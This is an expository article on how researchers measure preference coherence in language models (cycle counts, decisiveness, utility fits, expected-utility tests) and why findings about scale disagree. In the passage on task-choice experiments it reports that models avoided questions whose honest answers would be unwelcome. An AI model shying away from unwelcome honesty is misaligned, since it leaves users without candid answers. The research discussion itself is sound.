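# Measures of preference coherence in language models, and why they disagree about scale

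## What preference coherence is and how researchers get choices from a model

Preference coherence is the degree to which a language model's choices are consistent with a single stable ranking of the options. To measure it, researchers show a model two options, record which one it picks, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and check whether one ranking could have produced all the picks. Most of this work is in AI safety, where people want to know whether a very capable system that goes wrong would go wrong in a consistent direction.

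Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will act as if it pursued one consistent goal. Those who expect this rely on an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky made in his 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Roughly, an agent with conflicting preferences will sometimes choose an option that is worse by its own standards than another available one, and a sufficiently advanced agent will not do that. (A forum post, *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes the mathematics behind the first step.) Others expect AI to remain incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) had one group of people rank animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence and another group rank them by coherence, and the entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, doubts that models pursue a "single, coherent,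 narrow goal" but thinks their long-term coherence rises with capability. Both camps can now cite measurements of existing models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, report that preferences grow more coherent with scale. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, report that in several settings larger models are less consistent in their errors than smaller ones. However, Mazeika's team studied choices between outcomes, where no answer is correct, while Hägele's studied failures on tasks with a defined target.

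### Rankings, ties and gaps

In decision theory, x ≻ y means that the agent prefers x to y, and x ∼ y means that the agent is indifferent, rating the two as equally good. A preference relation is the full set of such comparisons over some options. For example, the options could be three outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues presented to their models: receiving a horse, a kayak, or $10.

The preference relation is complete if, for every pair of outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires, for example, that if horse ≻ kayak and kayak ≻ $10, then horse ≻ $10. If the agent has the first two preferences but chooses the $10 over the horse, the three comparisons form a preference cycle, and no ordering of the three outcomes can reproduce them.

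The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the classic argument that cyclic preferences are a defect. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. A dealer can trade her from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A, which leaves her with her original stamp and 30 cents poorer. The dealer can then repeat the trades. The argument assumes that at every point there is some sum she would still pay, which is open to dispute. Cycles can also arise from comparisons that are each sensible by themselves. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, an agent compares three boxes, each holding a red, a green and a blue ornament. The agent chooses between boxes 1 and 2 by the red ornament, between 2 and 3 by the green one, and between 3 and 1 by the blue one.

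Completeness can fail too. A person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, even after more reflection. Such options are incomparable for her, which is different from being tied. The distinction matters when one option improves slightly. If an agent is indifferent between the horse and the kayak, and prefers the kayak plus $10 to the kayak alone, then transitivity commits it to preferring the kayak plus $10 to the horse. If the horse and the kayak are incomparable, that preference doesn't follow, and the agent may still be unable to rank the kayak plus $10 against the horse.

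When preferences are complete and transitive, a utility function can represent them by giving each option a number, so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when x ≻ y. If an agent prefers a horse to a kayak and a kayak to $10, the utilities could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and 0, because only the order matters. With gambles, the spacing matters too. An agent has the expected utility property if the value it places on a gamble equals the probability-weighted average of the values of the outcomes. For such an agent, at most one of these two sets of numbers can be right, because a coin flip between the horse and the $10 has a utility of 2 under the first set, the same as the kayak, and 50 under the second, far more than the kayak.

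### Why a model gives probabilities

A language model may give different answers when asked the same question twice. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. At a setting called temperature 1, the software uses the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely token, and at 0 the software always picks that token. A model that gives "A" a 60% probability and "B" 40% at temperature 1 will answer "A" about 69% of the time at temperature 0.5 and every time at 0. The experimenter's choice of temperature therefore affects how firm a preference looks.

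Researchers record a choice probability, which is the probability that a model picks option x over option y. They can estimate it by asking the model many times and counting its answers, or they can read the probabilities of the answer tokens directly, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does, and rescale them to sum to one. If "A" has 63%, "B" has 27%, and other tokens share the remaining 10%, the choice probability for A is 63/90, or 70%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also works with single-token choices. Reading the probabilities avoids sampling noise but requires access to them. Probabilities read at the first token capture only the answer the model gives before writing out any reasoning.

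The definitions above assume yes-or-no preferences, so they must be adapted to choices that vary between trials. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a lenient version called the weak utility model, which requires the choices in every pair to agree with one fixed ranking at least half of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks the horse over the kayak in 80% of trials and the kayak over the $10 in 70%, the lenient rule requires it to pick the horse over the $10 in at least 50% of trials. The strict rule requires at least 80%, the larger of the two earlier figures. A model that picks the horse over the $10 in 60% of trials therefore passes the lenient test but fails the strict one.

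### The procedure in *Utility Engineering*

Several later studies borrow their method from Mazeika and colleagues, who wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes. In some, the model receives a kayak, becomes a fry cook at McDonald's, or spends three hours making an infographic on the history of mathematics. Others describe events in the world, such as global poverty falling by 10%, an asteroid devastating the Earth, or Japan granting citizenship to some AIs.

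Each question shows two outcomes as Option A and Option B, asks "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and tells the model to respond with only "A" or "B". This is a forced choice because the model may not answer "equal" or "neither". It is also a stated preference because the model only reports what it would prefer, and nothing happens as a result. The prompt does not specify what the world is like to begin with. The team concedes that a model that assumes cancer has already been cured might put a low value on news of a cure, so utilities from different models are not perfectly comparable.

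For each pair, the researchers collect ten answers at temperature 1, swap the two options, and collect ten more. They swap the options to cancel any position effect, which is a tendency to pick the first or second option, or a particular letter, regardless of its content. If a model picks the horse nine times out of ten when it is Option A and seven times out of ten when it is Option B, its choice probability for the horse is 16 out of 20, or 80%.

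Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a model's choice probability. If the true probability of choosing an option is 55% in both orders, most of the answers will favor the other option about one time in four. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this limited resolution but say preliminary experiments showed it was enough for estimating utilities. They also varied the temperature for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the average utilities they fitted barely changed, with correlations above 0.99. For GPT-4o, the number of samples mattered more than the temperature. These results suggest that temperature has little effect on how the outcomes are ranked. But the check covered only the fitted averages, so it provides little evidence about how far the choice probabilities lie from 50%, which temperature affects directly.

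Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about twenty times each. The team queried each model on 8,965 of them, about 7%, which produced roughly 179,000 answers per model. Software chose most of the pairs based on earlier answers. It began with a random set in which each outcome appeared twice, fitted initial utilities, and then added batches of up to 500 pairs, favouring outcomes with similar utilities and few comparisons so far. The data for fitting therefore contain more close calls than a random sample would. The researchers tested the fit on separate pairs drawn at random.

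The main text reports a sample of 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, but the appendix, which lists the models for "most experiments", has 28 open-source and 5 proprietary ones. The open-source models range from Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion, and the proprietary ones include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. These models are now old, but researchers still use the procedure. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the elicitation on seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* adapted it to 500 concepts and 12,500 comparisons, using token probabilities instead of repeated sampling.

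### What "scale" refers to

Strictly, a model's scale is its number of parameters. The cleanest way to study scale is to compare models of different sizes from one family, because they share an architecture and much of their training. Hägele and colleagues do this with Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, at sizes up to 32 billion parameters, though they call size an "imperfect proxy for intelligence". Comparisons within proprietary families are less exact, because developers often do not publish parameter counts and researchers have to rely on names such as "mini".

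Studies that compare models across families often plot a benchmark score instead of parameter count. Mazeika and colleagues write of coherence emerging "with scale", but the horizontal axis of their main plots is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. MMLU measures capability, which can rank models very differently from size. In their ordering, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters sits below Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion, a newer model about a ninth of its size. A trend along the MMLU axis could therefore reflect better training data or more training as a chat assistant as easily as size. Frontier models now score close together near the top of MMLU, so composite scores such as the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis are more useful. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), for example, correlates its measures with an intelligence score across 20 models.

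Finally, researchers can keep the same model and change how much it computes before it answers. Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning first, and users can often switch this on or off. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) runs models of several sizes both ways to compare the effect of reasoning with the effect of size. Hägele and colleagues also treat this extra computation as a form of scale. The original procedure leaves no room for written reasoning, because the model must respond with a single letter. Reasoning first may well change a model's choice probabilities, so a resulting change in measured coherence need not mean that a stable ranking has become clearer.

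A claim about coherence and scale relates a measure of coherence on the vertical axis to one of these horizontal axes. Each of the common measures below captures only part of preference coherence.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Rate of preference cycles | How often does a model pick x over y, y over z, and z over x? |
| Decisiveness | How far do choice probabilities lie from 50%, on average? |
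| Utility fit | How well does one numerical score per option predict the model's pairwise choices? |
| Expected utility property | Does the value placed on a gamble equal the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes? |
| Strict monotonicity | In what share of tests does improving an option never lower its rate of winning? |
| Rewording consistency | How far do answers stay the same when someone rephrases, reformats or translates the question? |
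| Error-incoherence | What fraction of a model's error comes from variation between runs and not from a consistent mistake? |

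## Counting cycles in a model's preferences

Researchers measure how often a model's preferences form a cycle by drawing three options and checking which one the model chooses in each pair. If the options are a horse, a kayak and $10, the three pairs have two possible answers each, so the model can answer in eight ways. Six of these fit a ranking. The other two are cycles, in which the model chooses the horse over the kayak, the kayak over the $10 and the $10 over the horse, or the reverse of all three.

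Since a model's answers vary, each set of three has some probability of producing a cycle. Let p(xy) be the probability that the model picks x over y. Then

P(cycle) = p(xy) × p(yz) × p(zx) + p(yx) × p(zy) × p(xz)

The multiplication assumes that the three answers are independent, which is reasonable if each question starts a fresh conversation. Researchers average the result over many sets of three. They can also ask about each pair once and count the cycles, which gives the same result on average.

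A model that flips a fair coin for every question has a 12.5% chance of producing each of the two possible cycles, or 25% in total. This is the baseline for a model with no preferences, but a model with preferences can exceed it. For example, a model might pick the horse over the kayak 80% of the time, the kayak over the $10 70% of the time, and the horse over the $10 60% of the time. Its majority choices form a ranking, but its chance of a cycle is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 26%. The rate never exceeds 25% for a model that satisfies strong stochastic transitivity.

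### How decisiveness changes the rate

Decisiveness, the average distance of a model's choice probabilities from 50%, has a large effect on the cycle rate even when the ranking stays the same. In the first two rows below, the model ranks the horse first, the kayak second and the $10 third, with equal gaps between them. The random variation in its answers follows a normal distribution, as in the Thurstone model that Mazeika's team fits to its data.

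| Horse over kayak | Kayak over $10 | Horse over $10 | Chance of a cycle | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69.4% | 22% | Ranking |
| 90% | 90% | 99.5% | 1.4% | Ranking |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | None |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 28% | Cycle |
| 95% | 95% | 5% | 86% | Cycle |

The cycle rate falls by a factor of about 16 from the first row to the second, and the only change is that the model follows its ranking more reliably.

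The algebra shows why. Write the three probabilities in each row as 0.5 + a, 0.5 + b and 0.5 + d. The formula then simplifies to

P(cycle) = 0.25 + ab − d(a + b)

If a model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, d is at least as large as a and b, so more is subtracted than added and the chance of a cycle falls below 25%. Doubling a, b and d, the three distances from 50%, quadruples the drop.

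Temperature alone can produce this effect. If the model in the first row has no position effect and its probabilities describe answers at temperature 1, its cycle rate is about 16% at temperature 0.5 and zero at temperature 0. Cycle rates from studies that used different temperatures are therefore not comparable.

A high cycle rate is hard to interpret. An indecisive model with a consistent ranking cycles 22% of the time, and an equally indecisive model whose majority choices form a cycle does so 28% of the time. A low rate leaves much less doubt, because a model can have one only if its choices are both firm and consistent.

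### Cycles and capability in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues found that the cycle rate falls sharply as MMLU accuracy rises, to below 1% in the largest models. Decisiveness also rises with MMLU accuracy. Both trends would appear if all the models ranked the 500 outcomes identically and those with higher accuracy followed that ranking more reliably, so the trends are not independent pieces of evidence.

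The largest models' low cycle rate is more informative than the trend. If the majority choices among three options form a cycle, sampling one choice per pair will also produce a cycle at least 25% of the time. An average rate of 1% therefore means that at most one set of three in 25 can have cyclic majority choices. Where the team measured cycles, the largest models' choices mostly fit a ranking firmly.

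It is less clear which sets of three options the team used to measure the rate. The researchers asked each model about only 7% of the possible pairs. If they had picked those pairs at random, only about one set in 2,700 would have had all three of its pairs covered. The paper says that the sets came from "the preference graph", which suggests that the team used only sets whose three pairs had all been asked about, but the appendix it cites for the procedure doesn't describe it. If so, the low rate is impressive, because the software favoured pairs with similar utilities, and such sets should contain many close calls. If the team instead filled in the missing pairs from the fitted utilities, majority cycles among those pairs could not appear, and the low rate would mostly reflect decisiveness.

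A better test would compare the observed cycle rate with the rate that a single, equally decisive noisy ranking would produce. Mazeika's team does not report this comparison. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* makes a similar one with a stricter transitivity condition, and rejects noise around a single ranking as the explanation in nearly all its combinations of model and task. *Do large language models rank moral values?*, which scores each presentation order separately, also finds majority cycles in several sets of Llama 4's moral choices. So models probably differ in more than the amount of noise around the same ranking, although less noise alone would be enough to produce the trend that Mazeika's team found.

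### Decisiveness and completeness

Mazeika and colleagues interpret rising decisiveness as "a form of emerging completeness", but add that it does not show whether the preferences are coherent or "merely random arrangements".

This interpretation conflicts with the paper's own definition of completeness, which allows for indifference, as does the standard axiom quoted in *There are no coherence theorems*. An agent that rated all 500 outcomes as equally good would have complete preferences, but if it picked at random when forced to choose, its decisiveness would be zero.

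The reverse can happen too. Someone who cannot compare losing the pyramids with losing the giant panda, but has to answer "A" or "B", might save the panda every time. Her choice probability would be 100%, and a researcher who saw only her answers could not tell that she found the two losses incomparable.

A choice probability near 50% could mean that the model is indifferent, that it cannot compare the options, or that different considerations determine its choice on different runs. A position effect could also produce it, because a model that always answers "A" scores exactly 50% once the researchers swap the options. Mazeika's team argues elsewhere in the paper that models use such position effects to express indifference. If so, the less capable models already had complete preferences over those pairs, and the number of strict preferences, rather than completeness, grows with capability.

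Average decisiveness doesn't show whether an even split reflects indifference or incomparability. Improving one option slightly, as with the kayak plus $10, can help tell them apart.

With twenty answers per pair, a model that picks either option with equal probability will land about 9 percentage points away from 50% on average. Decisiveness computed from raw counts therefore never reaches zero, even for a model with no preferences. The cycle formula doesn't have this bias, because the errors in the three estimates are independent and average out.

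### Choices that the model has to carry out

The models in *Utility Engineering* only stated their preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026), Wang, Lobanova and three co-authors had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then do the one they picked. The models range from Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 12 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which score 57.

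In one experiment, the options were 180 real questions from Quora in nine categories, such as factual lookups and relationship advice, and 20 "leisure" questions. To make the leisure questions, the team let models write about any topic and then had a model infer what question might have prompted each text. In another experiment, the options were 180 work assignments from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from real occupations. To save money, the team cut off the GDPval responses after 300 tokens, but it did not tell the models this before they chose. A third experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task.

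Economists speak of revealed preferences when people face the consequences of their choices. Here the consequences are slight, because the model has to do one of the two tasks anyway and nothing carries over to the next trial. The model also writes down its choice before starting the work, so the choice looks much like a stated preference. Still, doing these tasks is closer to what models do in practice than receiving a kayak is.

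The models shared many preferences. Nearly all of them liked the leisure questions best, and all 20 avoided requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments. The gap between the most and least popular categories typically corresponded to a 97% win rate. Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and they favoured professional and technical assignments over real estate ones. They chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

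To count cycles, the team split the Quora questions into 20 groups of ten, with one question from each category, and compared questions only within a group. This gave 900 pairs and 2,400 sets of three per model. Across the 20 models, the cycle rate fell as the intelligence score rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Decisiveness, which the paper calls preference strength, rose with the score, with a correlation of 0.51. Mazeika's two trends therefore appear with different questions, newer models and a different capability score. The objection from decisiveness applies here too, and the paper does not report how many cycles a single noisy ranking would produce.

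Position effects complicate the result. The team expresses them in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. With a position effect of 200 points, a model choosing between two equally attractive options picks the favoured position 76% of the time. On GDPval, Llama 3.3 70B had an effect of 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first option. Because the team randomized the positions, a model that always took the first option would be choosing between the two tasks at random, and it would cycle 25% of the time. The team therefore repeated the analysis without the models whose effect was 200 points or more.

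| Tasks | Models | Correlation of cycle rate with capability | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora, all models | 20 | −0.67 (p < 0.01) | −0.65 (p < 0.01) |
| Quora, without strong position effects | 14 | −0.60 (p = 0.02) | −0.43 (p = 0.13) |
| GDPval, without strong position effects | 13 | −0.25 (p = 0.42) | −0.22 (p = 0.48) |

The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme values affect it less. Across all 20 models, the GDPval cycle rate falls as capability rises, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.63 for six alternative measures of capability, including other benchmarks and release date. The team acknowledges that weak models with strong position effects could be making the GDPval trend look stronger than it is.

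It nevertheless considers the unfiltered results more representative, arguing that it should not matter whether cycles come from position effects or inconsistent utilities, because the preferences "are incoherent either way". That is a fair argument about how a model behaves, since a dealer could exploit either kind of cycle. It is less convincing if the aim is to find out whether the model has a stable ranking, because a model can have one and still favour the first option in close calls. The paper's measure of preference strength removes position effects, so its two measures of coherence treat the same behaviour differently.

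The filtered results don't rule out the trend, either. With 13 models, a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with true values from about −0.70 to 0.35. Nearly all the models that filtering removes answer without reasoning first (all six in the Quora analysis and six of the seven in GDPval). The models that reason have smaller position effects and average higher on the intelligence index (42 against 26 for the others). Part of the trend across all 20 models may therefore come from reasoning before answering rather than from general capability.

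Newer models do not always cycle less. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, also tested models as judges of which answer is better. GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7% of cases, against 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5, although both are more recent. These are judgments of quality, which may behave differently from preferences between outcomes or tasks. The baseline also differs, because the study excludes sets of three in which the same answer wins the first two comparisons, which rules out a cycle. A judge choosing at random would therefore produce cycles in more than 25% of the remaining cases.

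### Coherence scores that reward decisiveness

Some researchers use decisiveness itself as their measure of preference coherence. *Your model organisms might be fried*, a 2026 research note by a team at Arcadia Alignment, does this with a score called μ-decisiveness, and *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* adopts it. Researchers fit one utility per item to the model's choices, use the utilities to predict a choice probability P for every pair, and average |2P − 1| over all pairs. The score is 0 for a model that is indifferent between all items and 1 for a model that always picks the higher-ranked one.

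A model that rates everything as equal thus counts as having no coherence, even though its preferences are complete and transitive. Inconsistency also lowers the score. If a model firmly preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, the best-fitting utilities would be equal and the score would be close to 0. A low score can therefore come from weak preferences or from strong ones that conflict.

This problem affects how to interpret the results of *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, which studies how to give a model a new belief by training it on invented documents. Training the finished chat model directly lowered the score (multiplied by 100) from 65 to 33 for Qwen3-14B and from 85 to 42 for Llama 3.3 70B. The alternative, grafting, trains the model as it was before chat training and then adds the resulting change to the finished version. Grafting lowered the scores only to 45 and 73. The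 paper describes the difference as preserved preference coherence. Grafting certainly preserved more decisiveness, but the directly trained models may have kept much the same rankings and followed them less reliably.

Decisiveness also tracks size only loosely. The official Qwen3-14B scores 65, but a version that the grafting team trained from the same base model, with 200,000 instruction examples, scores 18. OLMo-3-32B, an open model, scores 61 in its final Instruct version and 33 in its final Think version, which learned to reason before answering. (The Think version also did worse on the team's questions about what is real, and the team suspects its chat format is the cause.) Evidently, training after the base model is complete can change decisiveness a great deal without changing size. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters but scores 68, well below Llama 3.3 70B. The Arcadia team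 likewise found that the score rises with capability within a model family, but that across families the relationship breaks down near the top.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* also defines a cycle rate using the standard formula, but it draws each set of three from neighbours in the fitted ranking of 500 concepts. Neighbours in such a long ranking are almost tied, so a model that behaved exactly as its fitted utilities predict would cycle close to 25% of the time, however decisive it was overall. The paper's cycle rates are therefore not comparable with the rates below 1% in *Utility Engineering*.

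## Fitting a utility function to the choices

A preference cycle involves only three options. To check whether one ranking can account for all of a model's choices, researchers fit a utility function and measure how well it predicts those choices. A separate test checks whether the model's choices between gambles have the expected utility property. Researchers often cite both results as evidence that models have "utilities", but a model can pass the first test and fail the second because its choices among sure outcomes do not determine how it values a gamble.

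### From choices to numbers

Because a language model's choices vary, the utility function has to predict probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues use a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced in the 1920s, in which utilities fluctuate from one comparison to the next. The utility of outcome x is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. The choice probability is then

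P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Software searches for the means and variances that come closest to the observed choice probabilities.

Suppose a language model picks the horse over the kayak 80% of the time and the kayak over the $10 70% of the time. If every outcome has a variance of 0.5, the denominator is 1, so the horse's mean must be 0.84 above the kayak's and the kayak's 0.52 above that of the $10. This puts the horse 1.37 above the $10, and the formula predicts a 91% chance that the language model picks the horse over the $10. If the variances can differ, the formula can produce any figure above 70% for this last pair, so the Thurstone model can fit some choices that violate strong stochastic transitivity, which would require at least 80% here. But if the true figure is 60%, no set of means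 and variances will reproduce all three probabilities.

The main alternative is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a single score s and no variance:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y)))

Under this formula, odds multiply. Odds of 4 to 1 for the horse over the kayak and 7 to 3 for the kayak over the $10 imply odds of 28 to 3 for the horse over the $10, or 90%. The Thurstone prediction with equal variances was 91%, so the choice between the two models usually makes little difference. Elo ratings in chess are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale.

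A language model follows the Bradley-Terry formula automatically within a single question. It computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows that this conversion is mathematically the same as adding random noise to every score and picking the highest. But the model computes new scores for each question, so the kayak could score well next to the horse and badly next to the $10. Fitting one utility per outcome across many questions tests whether the kayak is worth about the same each time.

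In both models, the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every mean in the Thurstone model does not change its predictions, and neither does doubling every mean and standard deviation.

### Predicting choices the fit has not used

Mazeika's team chose pairs with software that favoured closely matched outcomes, because a lopsided choice, such as falling poverty over an asteroid impact, reveals little about where either outcome belongs in the ranking. The team reports that choosing pairs this way gave higher accuracy than choosing them at random, for the same number of questions. On average, each outcome appeared in 36 of the 8,965 pairs.

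To measure utility fit, the team predicts the model's choices on pairs that it kept out of the fitting. For each of these pairs, it checks whether the outcome with the higher predicted probability is also the one that the model picked more often. The share of matches is the held-out accuracy. It rises steadily with MMLU accuracy, and the team concludes that larger models choose more like agents with a well-defined utility function. (Averaging over both presentation orders improves the fit considerably.)

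As with cycles, decisiveness could produce much of this trend. Held-out accuracy compares a prediction with the majority of twenty noisy answers. On pairs where a model picks its higher-ranked outcome 60% of the time, a perfect prediction will match the majority only about 81% of the time, counting ties as half. On pairs where it does so 90% of the time, a match is almost certain. A fairer test would compare each model's accuracy with what a perfect ranking could reach given that model's decisiveness.

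Newer models score high and differ little from one another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted utilities for seven models in each of four domains, with an average held-out accuracy of 94.4%. The lowest of the 28 results was 88.9%. Qwen3.5-9B, with nine billion parameters, averaged 93.6%, about the same as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 at 93.4%. The best model, Qwen3.6-Plus, averaged 95.6%. Accuracy varied more by domain than by model, with domain averages ranging from 92.1% for policies to 98.6% for religions. Seven models are too few to rule out a trend with scale, but accuracy is already so high that it could not increase much further.

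### Utilities inside the model

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether they could read the utilities from a model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers computes while it processes text. They showed the models each outcome on its own and trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of the activations, to predict the outcome's Thurstone mean and variance. They then used these predictions in place of the fitted utilities, which the ordinary fit can set to any number. The predictions' accuracy on pairwise choices improved with scale and came close to that of the ordinary fit in larger models.

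This is some evidence that the utilities are more than a convenient summary of the answers, since the model seems to compute something like them before it has anything to choose between. But a layer often has several thousand activations, and there are only 500 outcomes, so a probe could match the ordinary fit by memorizing a number for each outcome. Testing the probe on outcomes left out of its training would rule this out. The team also reports the best layer for each model, which slightly favours larger models because they tend to have more layers. Finally, a probe shows only that the information is present. To show that the model uses it, researchers would have to change the relevant activations and see whether the choices change.

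### Whether almost any choices would fit

A standard objection to all such results is that some utility function fits any behaviour. If a model's choices among the horse, the kayak and the $10 form a cycle, an analyst could treat "the kayak when the alternative is the horse" and "the kayak when the alternative is $10" as two different options, and do the same for the horse and the $10. The cycle then disappears, because the two kayak options can have different utilities. In the extreme case, the analyst assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the model did and 0 to everything else, which fits every observed choice but can't predict new ones.

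Philosophers have a related worry about representation theorems, which show that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, the agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Elliott's *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* explains that in the standard theorem, only one set of beliefs and utilities fits the agent's preferences. But that theorem applies to highly idealized agents, who have, among other things, infinitely precise degrees of belief. Elliott's own theorem is for ordinary subjects, who are often irrational. If even they have a representation, having one is not much of an achievement. A representation also describes an agent's choices without showing how the agent makes them, so nothing in the agent needs to correspond to the utility function.

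The objection is right about utility functions in general, but it has much less force against held-out accuracy. Mazeika's team wrote the 500 descriptions before asking any questions, and each outcome keeps the same mean and variance in every comparison, which severely restricts the choices the utilities can fit. There are 2^124,750 ways to choose one winner from every pair of 500 outcomes, and rankings can reproduce only about 2^3,767 of them. A model that settled each pair by a coin flip and then always repeated its answer would be perfectly decisive, but utilities fitted to its other choices would predict the held-out ones no better than chance. A high score therefore excludes both the "merely random arrangements" that the team worried about when it interpreted decisiveness and a model whose standards change completely from pair to pair.

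A good fit doesn't show what the ranking is based on. A model that always picked the more pleasant-sounding description would have an excellent utility fit, because pleasantness gives each outcome a single score. More capable models may well be better at recognizing which description is more pleasant, which would raise their held-out accuracy even if they weighed the same number of things against each other.

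A crude cue, such as whether a scenario follows or contradicts a teaching principle, can make a model's preferences look highly coherent. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) fitted Thurstone utilities to the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 between 144 teaching scenarios. A panel of education experts had helped to develop the 48 principles behind them, and each principle had one scenario that followed it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. Autenrieth asked about all 10,296 pairs ten times each and reports an accuracy of 92.79%, with no cycles in 99.78% of the sampled sets of three scenarios.

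Suppose instead that a model only sorted the scenarios into good, neutral and bad teaching, and chose at random within each group. Two thirds of the pairs contain scenarios from different groups, so a utility function with three values would predict all of those choices correctly and about half of the rest, for an accuracy of about 84%. GPT-5.1's choices therefore have more structure than such a model's would, but much less than the headline figure suggests. Autenrieth also appears to have measured accuracy on the same choices he used for the fit, although with so many pairs per scenario this should inflate it only slightly. His study covers only one model, so it cannot show a trend with scale.

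A good fit also doesn't show that a single ranking is the best description of the choices. The research on multiple latent orderings found that several rankings together predict choices better than one. Each outcome gets its own number, and this doesn't constrain how outcomes with related meanings should compare, so *Incoherent Values?* tests predictions on graded versions of the same outcome.

### What a gamble should be worth

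The expected utility property adds a stronger requirement, because it fixes the value of a gamble once the values of its outcomes are known. Take the fitted means from the earlier example, with the $10 at 0, the kayak at 0.52 and the horse at 1.37. A coin flip between the horse and the $10 should have a utility of

0.5 × 1.37 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.68

That is 0.16 above the kayak's utility, so the model should pick the coin flip over the kayak 56% of the time. If it does so only 30% of the time, the coin flip's fitted utility is about 0, no better than the $10, and the error is 0.68.

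Mazeika and colleagues ran this test on what they call standard lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0. They had each model compare the lotteries with other options, fitted a utility to each lottery, and measured how far, on average, the fitted utilities were from the probability-weighted utilities of the outcomes. This distance was smaller for models with higher MMLU accuracy.

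The size of the error is hard to interpret because the Thurstone model infers the gap between two outcomes from how reliably the language model picks the one it prefers. A language model might pick $20 over $10 every time because the answer is obvious, but vary its choice between a horse and a kayak because that is a matter of taste. The fit would then put a bigger gap between the two sums of money than between the horse and the kayak, even if the language model's choices between gambles implied the opposite. So a language model could handle gambles perfectly and still have a large error. For the error to be small, the language model must treat gambles consistently, and the reliability of its choices must also track differences in value.

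A model can get a small error just by being indifferent, and its error would be zero if it rated every outcome and gamble as equal. The test is therefore most informative for models that are decisive, as the larger ones are.

The team's implicit lotteries don't state probabilities. "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" is a gamble over which Democrat it will be, so its utility should be close to the average utility of the possible winners, weighted by how likely each is. The error again falls with capability, and its correlation with MMLU accuracy is −0.676. Mazeika's team takes this to mean that models build likelihoods into their utilities and do more than arithmetic on stated probabilities. That may be right, but a model that responded mainly to the word "Democrat" could produce the same result. It would give the lottery and all the candidates similar utilities, so the lottery's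 utility would be close to the weighted average whatever the weights were. Lotteries over outcomes with very different utilities would be more informative.

In a third experiment, the researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states, and gave the probability of moving from each start to each end. If one start leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other only 20% of the time, the first should be worth more by a definite amount. For each scenario, the researchers looked for end-state rewards that would explain the model's utilities for all four states. The remaining error fell with scale. As a control, they replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that working hard made a promotion less likely. The error stayed high, which shows that such a fit can fail. The control also suggests that the models relied on how the world usually works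 instead of the stated probabilities, which an agent with the expected utility property would have used.

### Testing the axioms one by one

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that preferences over gambles have the expected utility property exactly when they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity means that if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. Independence means that if an agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a mixture of L and N to a mixture of M and N in the same proportions.

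People often violate independence. Many prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with each chance of winning divided by four, so no utilities fit both answers.

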